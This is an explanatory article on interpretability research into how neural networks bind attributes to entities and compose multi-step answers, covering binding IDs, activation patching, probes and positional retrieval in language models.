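# Binding and composition failures when the right features are present

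## What a model needs besides the right features

A neural network turns its input into long lists of numbers, called activations, and computes its answer from them. Researchers can often find properties of the input in these numbers, such as the colour red in a picture or the city of Paris in a sentence. A property represented in the activations is called a *feature*. Most tasks need more than features. When an input describes several things, the network also has to represent which property belongs to which thing (*binding*). When an answer takes more than one step, the network has to combine the parts it represents into a result (*composition*). Networks fail at both, sometimes even when every feature the task needs is present.

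Two pictures illustrate binding. One contains a red square and a blue circle, the other a blue square and a red circle. Both pictures have the features red, blue, square and circle. They differ only in which *attribute* (the colour) goes with which *entity* (the thing that has the colour). A model that describes the first picture as "a blue square and a red circle" has made a *misbinding*. Both colours are in the picture, but the model has assigned them to the wrong shapes.

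### Adding and multiplying

Suppose a network stores colour in two numbers, with red = (1, 0) and blue = (0, 1), and shape in two more, with square = (1, 0) and circle = (0, 1). The easiest way to represent a whole picture is to add up the numbers for its objects. For a picture of a red square and a blue circle, the colours add up to (1, 0) + (0, 1) = (1, 1), and so do the shapes. A picture of a blue square and a red circle gives the same sums. Any later layer that works from these four numbers therefore receives the same input for both pictures and must give the same output. Making the later layers bigger or training them longer cannot help, because the sums don't record which colour goes with which shape.

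*On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks* (2020) describes the same ambiguity with fruit (a red apple and a green pear, or a green apple and a red pear) and calls it the "superposition catastrophe". The ambiguity matters because many researchers think that networks encode information as a weighted sum of feature vectors. This view is called the *linear representation hypothesis*, and much successful interpretability research relies on it. Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, point out that under a plain sum, a duck perched on a capybara and a capybara perched on a duck get the same representation.

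Multiplying each of an object's colour numbers by each of its shape numbers preserves which colour goes with which shape. The four products form a 2×2 matrix, with rows for red and blue and columns for square and circle. A red square's matrix has a 1 in the red row under "square" and zeros everywhere else. Adding the matrices of the two objects then gives a different result for each picture.

| | Red square, blue circle | Blue square, red circle |
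|---|---|---|
| Sum of colours | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Sum of shapes | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Sum of products, red row | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Sum of products, blue row | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |

The pairing is also easy to recover. Multiplying the matrix by the square's vector, (1, 0), picks out the first column, which gives the square's colour. That column is (1, 0), or red, for the first picture and (0, 1), or blue, for the second.

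A detector for "red is present" is right every time, whether the network has kept the pairing or lost it. On the sums, it reads the first colour number, which is 1 for both pictures. On the matrices, it adds up the red row and again gets 1 for both. Its success is therefore no evidence about the pairing.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, did this for real vision networks. They separate a scene's *feature code*, which lists the features present, from its *object code*, which lists the combinations present. You can work out the feature code from the object code, but not the other way round. In the two-picture example, if both pictures are equally likely, the feature code leaves one bit undecided. In their main test, they passed synthetic images through a network called DINOv2-Large. Each image contained 18 coloured shapes, with eight possible colours and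 eight possible shapes. They then trained classifiers on the network's summary vector, which represents the whole image. Compared with always guessing the more common answer, their best classifier removed 91% of the errors on features and 64% of the errors on objects. It recovered 42% of the information about objects that goes beyond the features. A different classifier recovered 94% of that information from the separate vectors for the patches of the image. So the network did contain information about which colours went with which shapes, but more than half of it was missing from the summary vector.

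### A second requirement

Composition can fail even when there is nothing to mix up. The question "Which currency do people use in the country where the Taj Mahal stands?" requires two lookups, from the Taj Mahal to India and from India to the rupee. A model might answer a separate question about each correctly and still fail on the combined one, because the result of the first lookup has to reach the part of the network that performs the second. *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks* lists composition as a separate problem from forming representations of objects.

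Some questions require both binding and composition. Given "Alice lives in Paris and Bob lives in Rome", a model asked to name Alice's country must first retrieve Paris rather than Rome, and then get from Paris to France. The answer "Italy" would suggest that the model wrongly bound Alice to Rome, then correctly got from Rome to Italy. The answer "Paris" would suggest that it retrieved the right city and stopped there. These are only hints, since a wrong answer alone doesn't show where the computation failed.

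### Decodable, used, correct

Three claims about a model are easy to confuse: that some information is *decodable* from its activations, that the model *uses* that information, and that the model's behaviour is correct. Testing each claim requires a different kind of experiment.

The most familiar test of binding is to pose questions and count the right answers. A good score can mislead, though. If most of the squares in a test are red, a model that has lost track of which colour goes with which shape will still do well by calling squares red. Good tests therefore include both pairings of the same features.

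To test whether information is decodable, researchers usually train a *linear probe*. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, split text into pieces called tokens and process them through a stack of layers. The network's vector for one token at one layer is a *hidden state*. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state and outputs yes or no depending on whether the sum passes a threshold. Researchers fit the weights on labelled examples and then test the probe on new ones. High accuracy means that the information can be decoded from the hidden state, but *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that it may be left over from earlier processing, in a place that no later computation reads.

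Low accuracy is harder to interpret, because a linear probe can miss information that a more flexible probe would find. When Huang and colleagues used linear probes on the summary vector, they recovered 0.8% of the information about objects beyond the features. Quadratic probes, which can multiply pairs of numbers in the vector, recovered 38%. A researcher with only the linear probes might have concluded that the pairing was absent.

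Researchers have to intervene on a model to find out whether it uses information, because that is a question about causes. The most common method is *activation patching*, which *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes as overwriting some activations during a run with activations saved from a run on a different input. In a simple example from *PatchLens* (2026), researchers run a model on "The Eiffel Tower is in", which it completes with "Paris", and save the activations. They then run it on "The Colosseum is in", which it completes with "Rome". Finally, they rerun the Colosseum prompt, but replace the activation at one layer and position with the one saved from the Eiffel Tower prompt. If the output moves towards "Paris", that activation was enough to carry the difference between the two prompts. If nothing changes, the difference was elsewhere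 or in several places at once. To study binding, the natural choice is a pair of inputs with the same features paired in opposite ways, so that a flipped answer cannot come from a new feature.

*Steering* is a related intervention. Researchers add a vector to the hidden state, at a strength they choose, instead of copying an activation from another run, and see how the output changes. The vector often comes from a probe, and *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) notes that researchers have used probe directions both to measure and to intervene. Several groups have found that the best direction for reading a property is not the best one for changing it. Wattenberg and Viégas suggest one reason. If a layer copies information about the previous word into the current word's hidden state, the same concept can appear there along two different directions, one for each word. A probe may do well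 by reading one direction while the model's next word depends mostly on the other. They consider this explanation plausible for transformers but have not tested it.

Information that a probe can decode from a model's activations may have little effect on the model's behaviour. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) examined a probe that separates true from false statements in the language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. The study split the model's activations into candidate features and made two rankings, one by how closely the features matched the probe and one by how strongly they affected the model's behaviour. The rankings overlapped by only about 12%. Removing features that ranked high on both lists flipped up to 27% of the model's outputs, compared with 6% for the same number of features that ranked high only on the probe list and 1% for random ones. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*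 (2026), researchers disturbed a model's activations and asked it where in a list of sentences the disturbance was. A probe could recover the location even when the model answered wrongly.

More surprisingly, a network can use activations from which a probe can decode very little. *Interpretable Cross-Lingual Alignment in Small Language Models* (2026) describes decodability as necessary but not sufficient for a causal role. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) provides evidence against its necessity, at least for linear probes. In vision networks that count objects, activation patching on the middle-layer vectors of image patches containing objects changed the predicted count, although probes could decode the count only weakly from those vectors. In the final layers, probes decoded the count well, but activation patching had no such effect. Perhaps each middle-layer vector encodes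 its own patch's contribution to the count rather than the total that the probes were trained to decode.

*The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) warns that a powerful intervention may change a model's behaviour by damaging other information in the same activations. An answer that merely gets worse is therefore weak evidence, and a change to the specific answer the researchers predicted is much more convincing.

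### Where the problem comes from

Psychologists found the binding problem in people before today's networks existed. In 1980 Treisman and Gelade, in *A Feature-Integration Theory of Attention*, proposed that people must attend to objects one at a time whenever only a combination of separable features, such as shape and colour, can tell the objects apart. The theory predicts that people will combine features wrongly when attention falls short, and Treisman and Schmidt reported in 1982 that they do. According to *Illusory conjunctions and the cerebral hemispheres*, observers who see a very brief display of blue As and red Bs quite often report a blue B or a red A. They less often report a colour or letter that was not in the display, such as a green A. This difference suggests that observers mostly perceived the features correctly but joined them wrongly. Psychologists call these errors *illusory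 conjunctions*. Campbell, Rane and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models*, used the binding problem to explain why AI models fail on scenes with several objects.

*On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks* traces a simple form of the difficulty in neural networks back to Frank Rosenblatt in 1961. The best-known attack came in 1988, when the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn argued in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* that a set of active features is not a structured representation. They also considered the obvious solution of building the role into the feature, so that "John loves Mary" becomes a set containing "John-subject", "loves" and "Mary-object". They objected that "Mary-object" and "Mary-subject" would have nothing in common except the spelling of their labels, and the labels play no part in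 how the network runs. Similarly, a network with unrelated features for "red square" and "red circle" could tell the two pictures apart, but nothing in it would connect the two reds. It would also need a separate feature for every combination, which means 64 features for eight colours and eight shapes.

In *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* (1990), Paul Smolensky writes that his work on the *tensor product* began as a response to Fodor and Pylyshyn. The method generalizes the multiplication from the two-picture example. Each element of a structure (a *filler*, such as "Mary") has a vector, and so does each position (a *role*, such as "object"). For each filler-role pair, the network multiplies every number in one vector by every number in the other, which gives a matrix. It then stores the sum of these matrices. With the convenient ones and zeros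 of the two-picture example, each cell of the matrix amounts to a detector for one combination. The method also works when the vectors are arbitrary patterns spread over many units, and "Mary" keeps the same vector in every role. The network can recover a filler exactly from its role as long as no role vector is a weighted sum of the others.

Binding two vectors of 1,000 numbers each this way takes a million products, and every level of nesting multiplies the size again. *How to Build Marcus's Algebraic Mind* (2026) cites an estimate by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus of around ten million units for a structure five levels deep. Wattenberg and Viégas describe more compact schemes. In one, the network passes each object's features through a different matrix before adding them, so the sum has only as many numbers as each original vector. The two pictures then have different sums, because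 red goes through the square's matrix in one and the circle's in the other. Using one matrix for colours and another for shapes would not help, because both pictures would again have the same sum. Another possibility is a *binding ID*, a marker that a language model adds to an entity and to its attribute so that it can match them later.

There is now some evidence that trained networks do something like this. In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) fitted an explicit tensor-product formula, followed by a linear map to match dimensions, to the internal vectors of several kinds of network, including seven large language models. Replacing the networks' own vectors with the formula's left behaviour largely unchanged. Smolensky is one of the paper's authors. A close fit does not prove that a network literally computes these products,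 since other schemes can represent the same structure. The editing experiments provide stronger evidence. Starting from "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", the researchers changed the role of "clever" in the representation from subject adjective to object adjective, without changing the words. The model then behaved as if it had read "the doctor helped the clever lawyer".

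## Exchanging the markers that link people to countries

McCoy and colleagues edited a model's vectors so that an adjective described a different noun. Three years earlier, Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, had changed pairings by editing something simpler, the binding IDs that link each person to a country. They gave language models short passages stating, for example, that Alice lives in France's capital and Bob in Thailand's, and asked which city one of them lived in. When they added vectors to a few hidden states, the model placed Alice in Bangkok and Bob in Paris, although the passage had not changed.

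The model can't have learned in training that this Alice lives in France, so it has to represent the pairing in its activations. It also has to use a fact from training, that the capital of France is Paris, so the task involves a little composition.

### A marker on each name and country

The simplest way to link Alice to France would be to write "France" into the hidden state at "Alice". These models can't do that because they process text from left to right, and "France" comes later. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models*, point out that the hidden state at an entity can still contain an address, which the model associates with the attribute when it reaches the attribute. The model may therefore have kept the pairing even if a probe fails to find France at "Alice".

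A binding ID is an address of this kind. Feng and Steinhardt propose that the model works in four steps:

1. It gives each pair a marker, k, that doesn't depend on the name or the country. The first pair gets k = 0 and the second gets k = 1.
2. In the activations at each name, it stores the name and the marker.
3. In the activations at each country, it stores the country and the marker.
4. When a question mentions Alice, it retrieves the country whose marker matches Alice's.

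They also propose that the model attaches a marker by simple addition:

entity activation = f_E(e) + b_E(k)

attribute activation = f_A(a) + b_A(k)

Here f_E(e) is a vector for the entity, such as Alice, and f_A(a) is a vector for the attribute, such as France. Each marker has one vector for entities, b_E(k), and another for attributes, b_A(k). These two vectors can differ, as long as the model can match them.

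Unlike in the example of the red square and the blue circle, addition preserves the pairing here because a language model has separate hidden states for "France" and "Thailand". Each sum contains only one country and one marker.

### Moving activations around

If this account is right, the activations at "France" contain only two things that matter for the answer, the country and the marker 0. Researchers should then be able to replace them with the activations of another country that came first in its own passage. Suppose a second passage begins by saying that Carol is in the capital of Japan. After the activations at "Japan" are copied over those at "France", the model should answer that Alice is in Tokyo and Bob is still in Bangkok. Feng and Steinhardt call this property *factorizability*.

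They tested it on LLaMA-30B, a language model from Meta, and kept the activations at the other names and countries fixed so that the change could not spread through them. The model's answers matched the prediction. When they replaced both the first name and the first country, the model answered questions about the new person with the new country. For questions about the old person, whose activations were gone, it gave all the candidate answers roughly equal probability.

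The model might still be pairing each name with the nearest country, so Feng and Steinhardt tested *position independence*. The models they studied apply position information inside every attention layer instead of adding it to the hidden state once at the start, so the researchers could change a token's apparent position without changing its hidden state. They moved the two names past each other, one step at a time, until the names had traded places. If the pairing depended on position, the answers should have switched, but they hardly changed. Moving the countries had a small effect, because the model gave a higher probability to whichever country came later, no matter which person the question was about.

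Feng and Steinhardt treat that effect as a bias and correct for it with *calibrated accuracy*. They adjust each answer's log probability by subtracting the typical value for its position (first or second), then count how often the right answer scores higher than the other. With two pairs, random guessing gives an accuracy of 0.5.

The markers may still be related to order even though they are independent of position, because the researchers moved the names and countries after the model had already assigned the markers. *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (Dai, Heinzerling and Inui, 2024) found that a direction in the hidden states tracks the order in which entities appear and affects which attribute the model retrieves. Adding filler words at the start of a passage changes the entities' token positions but not their order.

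### The exchange

The tests so far moved whole activations or changed their apparent positions. To change the pairing alone, Feng and Steinhardt had to isolate the markers. They couldn't measure b_A(0) or b_A(1) directly, but they could estimate the difference between them. They averaged the activations at the second country over many passages and subtracted the average at the first country. Because the countries varied from passage to passage, their own vectors should cancel out, which leaves

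Δ_A = b_A(1) − b_A(0).

Adding Δ_A to the activations at "France" turns f_A(France) + b_A(0) into f_A(France) + b_A(1). Subtracting it from the activations at "Thailand" changes that country's marker from b_A(1) to b_A(0). This exchanges the two countries' markers and leaves the vectors for the countries themselves unchanged. The researchers found a similar difference for names and used it to exchange the markers of Alice and Bob.

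The table gives the marker on each word after each edit, the answer the theory predicts for Alice, and the calibrated accuracy of LLaMA-30B over many such passages. Accuracy always means agreement with the original passage.

| Markers exchanged | Alice | France | Bob | Thailand | Predicted city for Alice | Accuracy, first person | Accuracy, second person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Paris | 0.99 | 1.00 |
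| Countries only | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | Bangkok | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Names only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Bangkok | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Paris | 0.97 | 0.99 |

Scrambled hidden states would have left the model guessing, with accuracy near 0.5. Instead it almost always preferred the other person's city.

The double exchange, which edits the names as well as the countries, is the most informative control. With four edits instead of two, accuracy went back to 0.97–0.99. The binding-ID account predicts this, because Alice and France now both have marker 1 and so match again. Whether two markers match matters much more than which marker they share. If the added vectors had worked by damaging the hidden states, or by pushing the model towards one particular city, the answers should have stayed wrong after the extra edits.

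Feng and Steinhardt also repeated the edits with vectors of the same length in random directions. Accuracy stayed between 0.97 and 1.00, so an edit of this size changes the answers only if it is in the right direction.

The experiment did not include training probes for the names and countries before and after the exchange. But the model's answers are good evidence that these features survived. To answer that Alice is in Bangkok, the model still has to retrieve Thailand from the passage and look up its capital.

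### Other tasks, and one that works differently

In a harder version of the task, LLaMA-65B also used the new pairing in further steps of reasoning. The passage again gives each person a country, but the question adds facts such as "the person living in Paris likes tan" and asks which colour someone likes. The model has to go from the person to their country, then to its capital, then to the colour. Without any edit, accuracy was 0.73 for the first person and 0.79 for the second. Exchanging one set of markers reduced it to between 0.24 and 0.28, and exchanging both brought it back to 0.71 and 0.77. The low scores are close to what you would get by swapping the model's right and wrong answers, so the model apparently followed the same steps but started from the wrong country.

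In most of the tasks, each name is in the same sentence as its attribute, so the markers might only reflect grammar. To test this, Feng and Steinhardt wrote passages that list both names first and then both countries, with the word "respectively". They used the marker differences from these passages in the ordinary capitals task, this time with three people. Removing the task's own marker differences lowered accuracy to about chance (0.33). Adding the differences from the "respectively" passages then raised it to 0.87, close to the 0.88 from the task's own. Differences from passages about who likes which fruit gave 0.80, those from passages about coloured shapes gave 0.71, and random directions gave 0.31. The model seems to use much the same markers for people, fruit and shapes.

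Feng and Steinhardt found evidence of binding IDs in every sufficiently large model they tested from the LLaMA and Pythia families, and their interventions worked more reliably as the models got bigger. But they found a task that one model solves in another way. They gave Tulu-13B, a model trained to follow instructions, a multiple-choice question about whether a film review was positive or negative. The options came before the review, so the model had to connect each letter with its option before it had the information to choose between them.

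Two versions of the prompt listed the same options in the same order but with the letters swapped. In one, "Negative" was option C and "Positive" was option A, and in the other, "Negative" was A and "Positive" was C. Under the binding-ID account, the activations at "Negative" should be the same in both versions, since they would contain the word and the marker 0, so copying them from one version to the other should have no effect. But copying the activations at just the last piece of the word "Negative" and the space after it switched the model's answers almost completely.

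Those activations must have contained the letter as well as the option. Feng and Steinhardt call this *direct binding*. It is possible here because the letter comes before the option, so the model can copy the letter forwards. A model that uses binding IDs in one format therefore may not use them in another, even when both formats require it to connect pairs of words.

### How natural errors might arise

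The researchers caused the errors in all of these experiments. A model that answers correctly 99% of the time has evidently not mixed up its own markers, and exchanging them doesn't explain why unedited models make binding errors. Feng and Steinhardt did find one clue in the distances between markers.

The researchers took passages with two pairs, this time with LLaMA-13B, and gave both pairs the same marker by subtracting the difference between their markers. Accuracy fell to chance, as expected when both countries match both names. They then combined marker differences in various proportions to make new vectors, and added these to each pair. Most of the combinations worked as markers, even ones well outside the range of the originals. So the markers seem to belong to a continuous region of activation space, the *binding subspace*. This subspace was later used to build probes that read whole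 propositions out of a model.

Accuracy was near 50% when the vectors for the two pairs' markers in this region were close together, and consistently high when they were far apart. Feng and Steinhardt speculate that some attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, compare the markers. If so, a model could represent every name and country correctly and still retrieve the wrong country because two of its markers were too similar.

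Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026), in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, found a similar pattern in longer passages that give several facts about each person. In Llama3-8B, the relevant part of activation space divides into a grid of cells, one for each combination of person and type of fact. The researchers gradually moved the activations of an attribute, such as the city Berlin, across this grid. The model's score for the right answer was highest inside the right cell and fell smoothly with distance from its centre. Beyond the cell's boundary, a different answer scored higher. Drift in a hidden state could therefore be enough to cause a misbinding, although the researchers induced the errors in this experiment.

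The best available test on ordinary errors gives little support to the simplest version of this idea. Ravulapalli and Chadha gave models lists of entities, each with an assigned task, followed by 256 tokens of filler and a question about one of the entities. They checked in seven models whether errors were more common when the entities' vectors overlapped more. The entity's position in the list predicted errors with scores between 0.593 and 0.843, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Adding the overlap improved these scores by less than 0.005. When a model answered wrongly, its answer belonged to the entity with the most similar vector in 12–19% of cases, against 20% expected by chance.

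This doesn't settle the matter, because Ravulapalli and Chadha measured the overlap between different entities' whole vectors, f_E(e) + b_E(k), while the theory is only about the markers, b_E(k). Two names could have quite different vectors overall and nearly identical markers. A proper test would have to isolate the markers on questions that a model gets wrong without any intervention.

Ravulapalli and Chadha also use a simple formula to show why counting wrong answers can't locate the failure. Let s be the probability that a model keeps the right value, a the probability that it can get at a value it has kept, and c the probability of a lucky guess. Then

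accuracy = c + (1 − c) × s × a.

A model that keeps the value half the time and always finds it (s = 0.5, a = 1) has the same accuracy as one that always keeps the value and finds it half the time (s = 1, a = 0.5). With binding IDs, a model might assign bad markers, or assign good markers and match them badly.

The passages in Feng and Steinhardt's experiments were also short, with only two or three pairs. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) found that retrieval by order works well in lists this short but becomes unreliable in the middle of longer ones.

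### When the prompt asks for an exchange

The text itself can also change a pairing. Oh and Demberg (2026) studied this in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, using prompts in which Box R contains a rabbit, Box S contains a sock and Box T contains a toy. The prompt then says to swap the items in R and S, and asks what is in Box R. A model could update its pairings as soon as it reads about the swap, or it could keep the original pairings, remember that R and S were swapped, and look up the original contents of Box S when asked.

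Activation patching in Google's Gemma-9B mostly supported the second possibility. Information about the sock reached the answer directly from where the prompt first mentioned it, rather than through an updated Box R. Information about the boxes mattered mainly after the swap instruction, and most of all at the end of the prompt. Just 38 of the model's 672 attention heads were enough to answer 89% of the questions correctly. The full model answered all of them correctly, and random sets of 38 heads answered 34% correctly.

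Oh and Demberg then adapted Feng and Steinhardt's intervention to these heads. In two Gemma models and two Llama models, changing the binding ID redirected the heads' attention to the corresponding object and shifted the model's answer towards it. An attention head weights earlier tokens by comparing a *query* vector from the current token with *key* vectors from the earlier ones. In the Gemma models, the binding information was clearly present in both, while in the Llama models it was mostly in the keys. An intervention designed for one model family may therefore miss the markers in another.

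### Why models learn to use markers

None of this explains why training produces markers. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained small networks from scratch to find out. Each input had two entity-attribute pairs followed by a query. For example, the right answer to "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob" is "tall". The actual inputs used arbitrary tokens, with new pairings every time, so the networks couldn't memorize which attribute went with which entity.

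After training, Li and Webb intervened at the query, unlike Feng and Steinhardt. They computed the average hidden state for queries about each of the two entities, then subtracted one average and added the other. They estimated these averages on half of the entities and tested them on the other half. If the network had learned markers that don't depend on particular words, it should then give the other entity's attribute. They call the share of cases in which this happens the *flip rate*.

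The flip rate depended strongly on how varied the training data were. It was 23% with a vocabulary of five tokens and close to 100% with all the larger vocabularies. In another experiment, the researchers let some tokens appear only as entities and others only as attributes. The flip rate was 100% when no tokens were restricted in this way and 44% when all of them were.

A companion experiment suggests why variety matters. Networks saw three tokens in the pattern ABA or ABB, then the first two tokens of a new sequence, which they had to complete in the same pattern. When each token could play only one role during training, networks with a small vocabulary learned which tokens belonged to which role. They did very well on new examples of the same kind but failed when Li and Webb reversed the roles. Networks with a large vocabulary handled the reversal. Networks with small vocabularies and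 no restriction on roles also relied on a statistical shortcut at first, but when Li and Webb kept training them long after they had mastered the task, the flip rate eventually rose sharply. A network can therefore answer almost every question correctly for a while without using the mechanism its answers seem to require.

The design of the network mattered much less. A network without attention, which received all the tokens as a single long vector, also had a flip rate of 100% on the binding task. Li and Webb conclude that varied data, rather than the transformer architecture, is the main cause of these mechanisms. Training data also mattered in *Seeing to Generalize* (2026), where adding images to a language model's training made its binding depend less on position and more on abstract markers. However, the particular strategy varied with the component that processed the images and even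 with the random numbers at the start of training.

In Li and Webb's binding test, the first pair always occupied the first two places in the input, and the second pair the next two. Their vector might therefore represent an abstract marker, or it might just make the network copy the fourth token instead of the second. Either would produce a flip. Feng and Steinhardt could separate these possibilities because they moved the names and countries independently of their hidden states and exchanged markers on both sides of a pair. Li and Webb changed only the query, so their evidence that small networks learn true binding IDs is weaker than the evidence from LLaMA-30B.

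## Retrieving an entity from the middle of a long list

A language model needs a separate marker for each pair in a passage, so it has to keep many more markers distinct with twenty pairs than with two or three. Models have trouble keeping them distinct in the middle of a long list, partly because of what the markers represent.

### A direction for first, second and third

In 2024, Dai and colleagues studied passages that put seven objects in seven boxes, for example the coffee in Box Z, the stone in Box M and the map in Box H. They asked about a box, collected the hidden states at its name in the question, and applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. In the middle layers of Llama2-7B, the hidden states lined up along one of these directions in the order the boxes appeared in the passage. The researchers call the small part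 of activation space that contains this direction the *ordering-ID subspace*.

Moving a hidden state along this direction changes the answer. In one passage, the model correctly answered that Box Z contained the coffee. The researchers then shifted the hidden state at "Z" in equal steps. One step changed the answer to the stone, the second object in the list, and two steps changed it to the map, the third. Three steps gave the map again instead of the coat, which came next. Four, five and six steps gave the string, the watch and the meat, the last three objects. The repeated answer suggests that each position in the list corresponds to a range along the direction rather than a single point.

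This fits with the position independence that Feng and Steinhardt found, because a marker that means "second" would still apply if the entity's location in the text changed but its order in the list did not. When Dai and colleagues put filler of different lengths before the list, values along the direction correlated strongly with order and hardly at all with token position.

Dai and colleagues also wrote passages that mention an apple and Box E without saying the apple is in the box. An object's value along the direction still correlated strongly with the value of the box mentioned with it, though slightly less than in the ordinary passages. So the direction seems to represent a place in a sequence, which the model then uses to match boxes with objects.

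More recent work suggests that models track an entity's position by counting facts rather than names. Zhou (2026), in *The Geometry of Contextual Relations*, gave three models passages such as "Alice and Bob eat the apple. Carol eats the pear." Carol is the third name but belongs to the second fact. In at least 96% of cases where the question was about someone like Carol, the hidden state at the end of the prompt was closer to the typical state for the second fact than to the one for the third name.

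Zhou also measured how this hidden state changes when the question switches from one fact to another, and averaged the change over many lists. Zhou then added this average to the hidden state for questions about new lists, with new names and foods, to test whether the model would answer from a different place in the list. With four facts, it did so in 84% of cases in Qwen2.5-7B, 54% in Gemma-3-4B and 36% in Llama-3.1-8B. Random vectors of the same length almost never had this effect. The models therefore represent a position such as "second fact" in partly the same way across unrelated passages.

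### Three ways to find an answer

Gur-Arieh and colleagues asked whether order is enough to explain retrieval from longer lists. They describe three mechanisms a model could use, which differ in what the model stores at the end of the question:

- The *positional mechanism* stores the place of the relevant entry, such as "second", and retrieves the answer from that place.
- The *lexical mechanism* stores the word that the question asks about, such as "Ann", and retrieves whatever goes with that word.
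- The *reflexive mechanism* stores a pointer to the answer itself and follows it back to where the answer appears in the list.

All three normally give the same answer, so the researchers built pairs of prompts that pull them apart.

| | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | Ann loves ale | Joe loves jam | Pete loves pie | Tim loves tea | What does Tim love? |
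| Other prompt | Joe loves ale | Ann loves pie | Pete loves jam | Tim loves tea | What does Ann love? |

The answer to the other prompt is "pie". The researchers save the hidden state at that prompt's last token, at a layer where the model has computed what to look for but has not yet retrieved it. They then patch this state into the same place in a run on the original prompt.

One patch can distinguish all three mechanisms because each leads to a different answer. If the saved state contains "second", the model will use the second entry of the original prompt and answer "jam". If it contains "Ann", the model will look up Ann and answer "ale". If it contains a pointer to "pie", the model will find that word in the third entry and answer "pie". If the patch does nothing, the model will still answer "tea".

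The reflexive mechanism is necessary because these models process text from left to right. If the list contains "Tim loves tea" and the question is "Who loves tea?", the lexical mechanism would have to find a name whose hidden state also contains "tea". But the model computes the hidden state at "Tim" before it reaches "tea", so that state cannot contain "tea". The model can instead store a pointer to "Tim" in the hidden state at "tea". When the question mentions tea, the model copies the pointer from the earlier "tea" to the end of the prompt and follows it to "Tim".

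An experiment that blocked attention supports this account. When the answer came first in its entry, accuracy fell to 6% after the researchers stopped the word in the question from attending to its earlier appearance in the list and to the token just after it. When the answer came last, accuracy was still 90% after they stopped that word from attending to any of the entities. The lexical mechanism needs only the word in the question at this stage, while the reflexive mechanism has to retrieve its pointer from the list.

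An answer of "pie" could also mean that the patch had copied the finished answer across. To rule this out, the researchers replaced "pie" in the other prompt with a word that was missing from the original, such as "cod". After the patch, the model did not answer "cod". This is what you would expect if the patch carried a pointer to a word that was not in the original prompt. When they patched one layer later, the model did answer "cod". By then the hidden state contained the answer itself, so the model could give it even though it was not in the list.

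### Blurred positions

Gur-Arieh and colleagues ran these patches on nine models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. They tested all nine on at least one of two tasks, and two of them on ten tasks, whose subjects ranged from people performing music to objects in boxes. The lists had up to 20 entries.

The positional mechanism worked well at both ends of the list. If the saved state contained "first" or "last", the model nearly always answered from the first or last entry. In the middle, this mechanism accounted for only about 20% of the answers in Gemma-2-2B. Many of the other answers came from nearby entries, as if the model had only an approximate position. The rest mostly followed the lexical or reflexive mechanism. Of these two, the reflexive mechanism dominated when the answer came first in its entry, and the lexical mechanism when it came last.

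The same pattern appeared across the models and tasks, and it grew stronger as the number of entries increased from 3 to 20. Because longer lists also contain more text, the researchers added filler to the shorter ones until every prompt was as long as one with 20 entries. The filler made little difference, so the number of things to bind seems to matter more than the length of the prompt.

Zhou's measurements suggest a geometric reason. In lists of up to eight facts, the typical hidden states for "first", "second", "third" and so on form a chain, and its later links are shorter. Suppose that a model chooses the fact whose typical state is nearest, and that random noise with standard deviation σ shifts the hidden state in every direction. If the nearest wrong state is a distance d away, noise will carry the hidden state past the halfway point with probability

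P(Z > d / 2σ),

where Z is a standard normal variable. This is 2% when d = 4σ and 16% when d = 2σ. A fact in the middle has a neighbour on each side, so its total risk is higher still. In Zhou's experiments, the distance to the nearest neighbour explained 82% of the variation within each model in how reliably the added vector reached a fact. The first fact was the easiest to reach, and in most lists the last was slightly easier than those just before it.

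Gur-Arieh and colleagues turned their own findings into a formula. Let p, l and r be the places of the entries that the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms select. The formula gives the answer in entry i the score

score(i) = w_pos × N(i; p, σ²) + w_lex × [i = l] + w_ref × [i = r].

N is a normal curve centred on p. Its width σ depends on p, so it can be narrow at the ends of the list and wide in the middle. Each square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. The lexical and reflexive mechanisms therefore each raise the score of exactly one entry, while the positional mechanism raises the scores of several. The researchers fitted the weights and the width to the patching results, then converted the scores into probabilities and compared these with the model's probabilities on held-out patches.

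They measured the match with a similarity score that is 1 when two probability distributions are identical and 0 when they do not overlap. The table gives the results for Gemma-2-2B on the music task, where each entry contains three entities.

| Formula | Answer first in entry | Answer in middle | Answer last |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three mechanisms, blurred position | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| All three mechanisms, exact position | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
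| Blurred position only | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Exact position only | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Same probability for every entry | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

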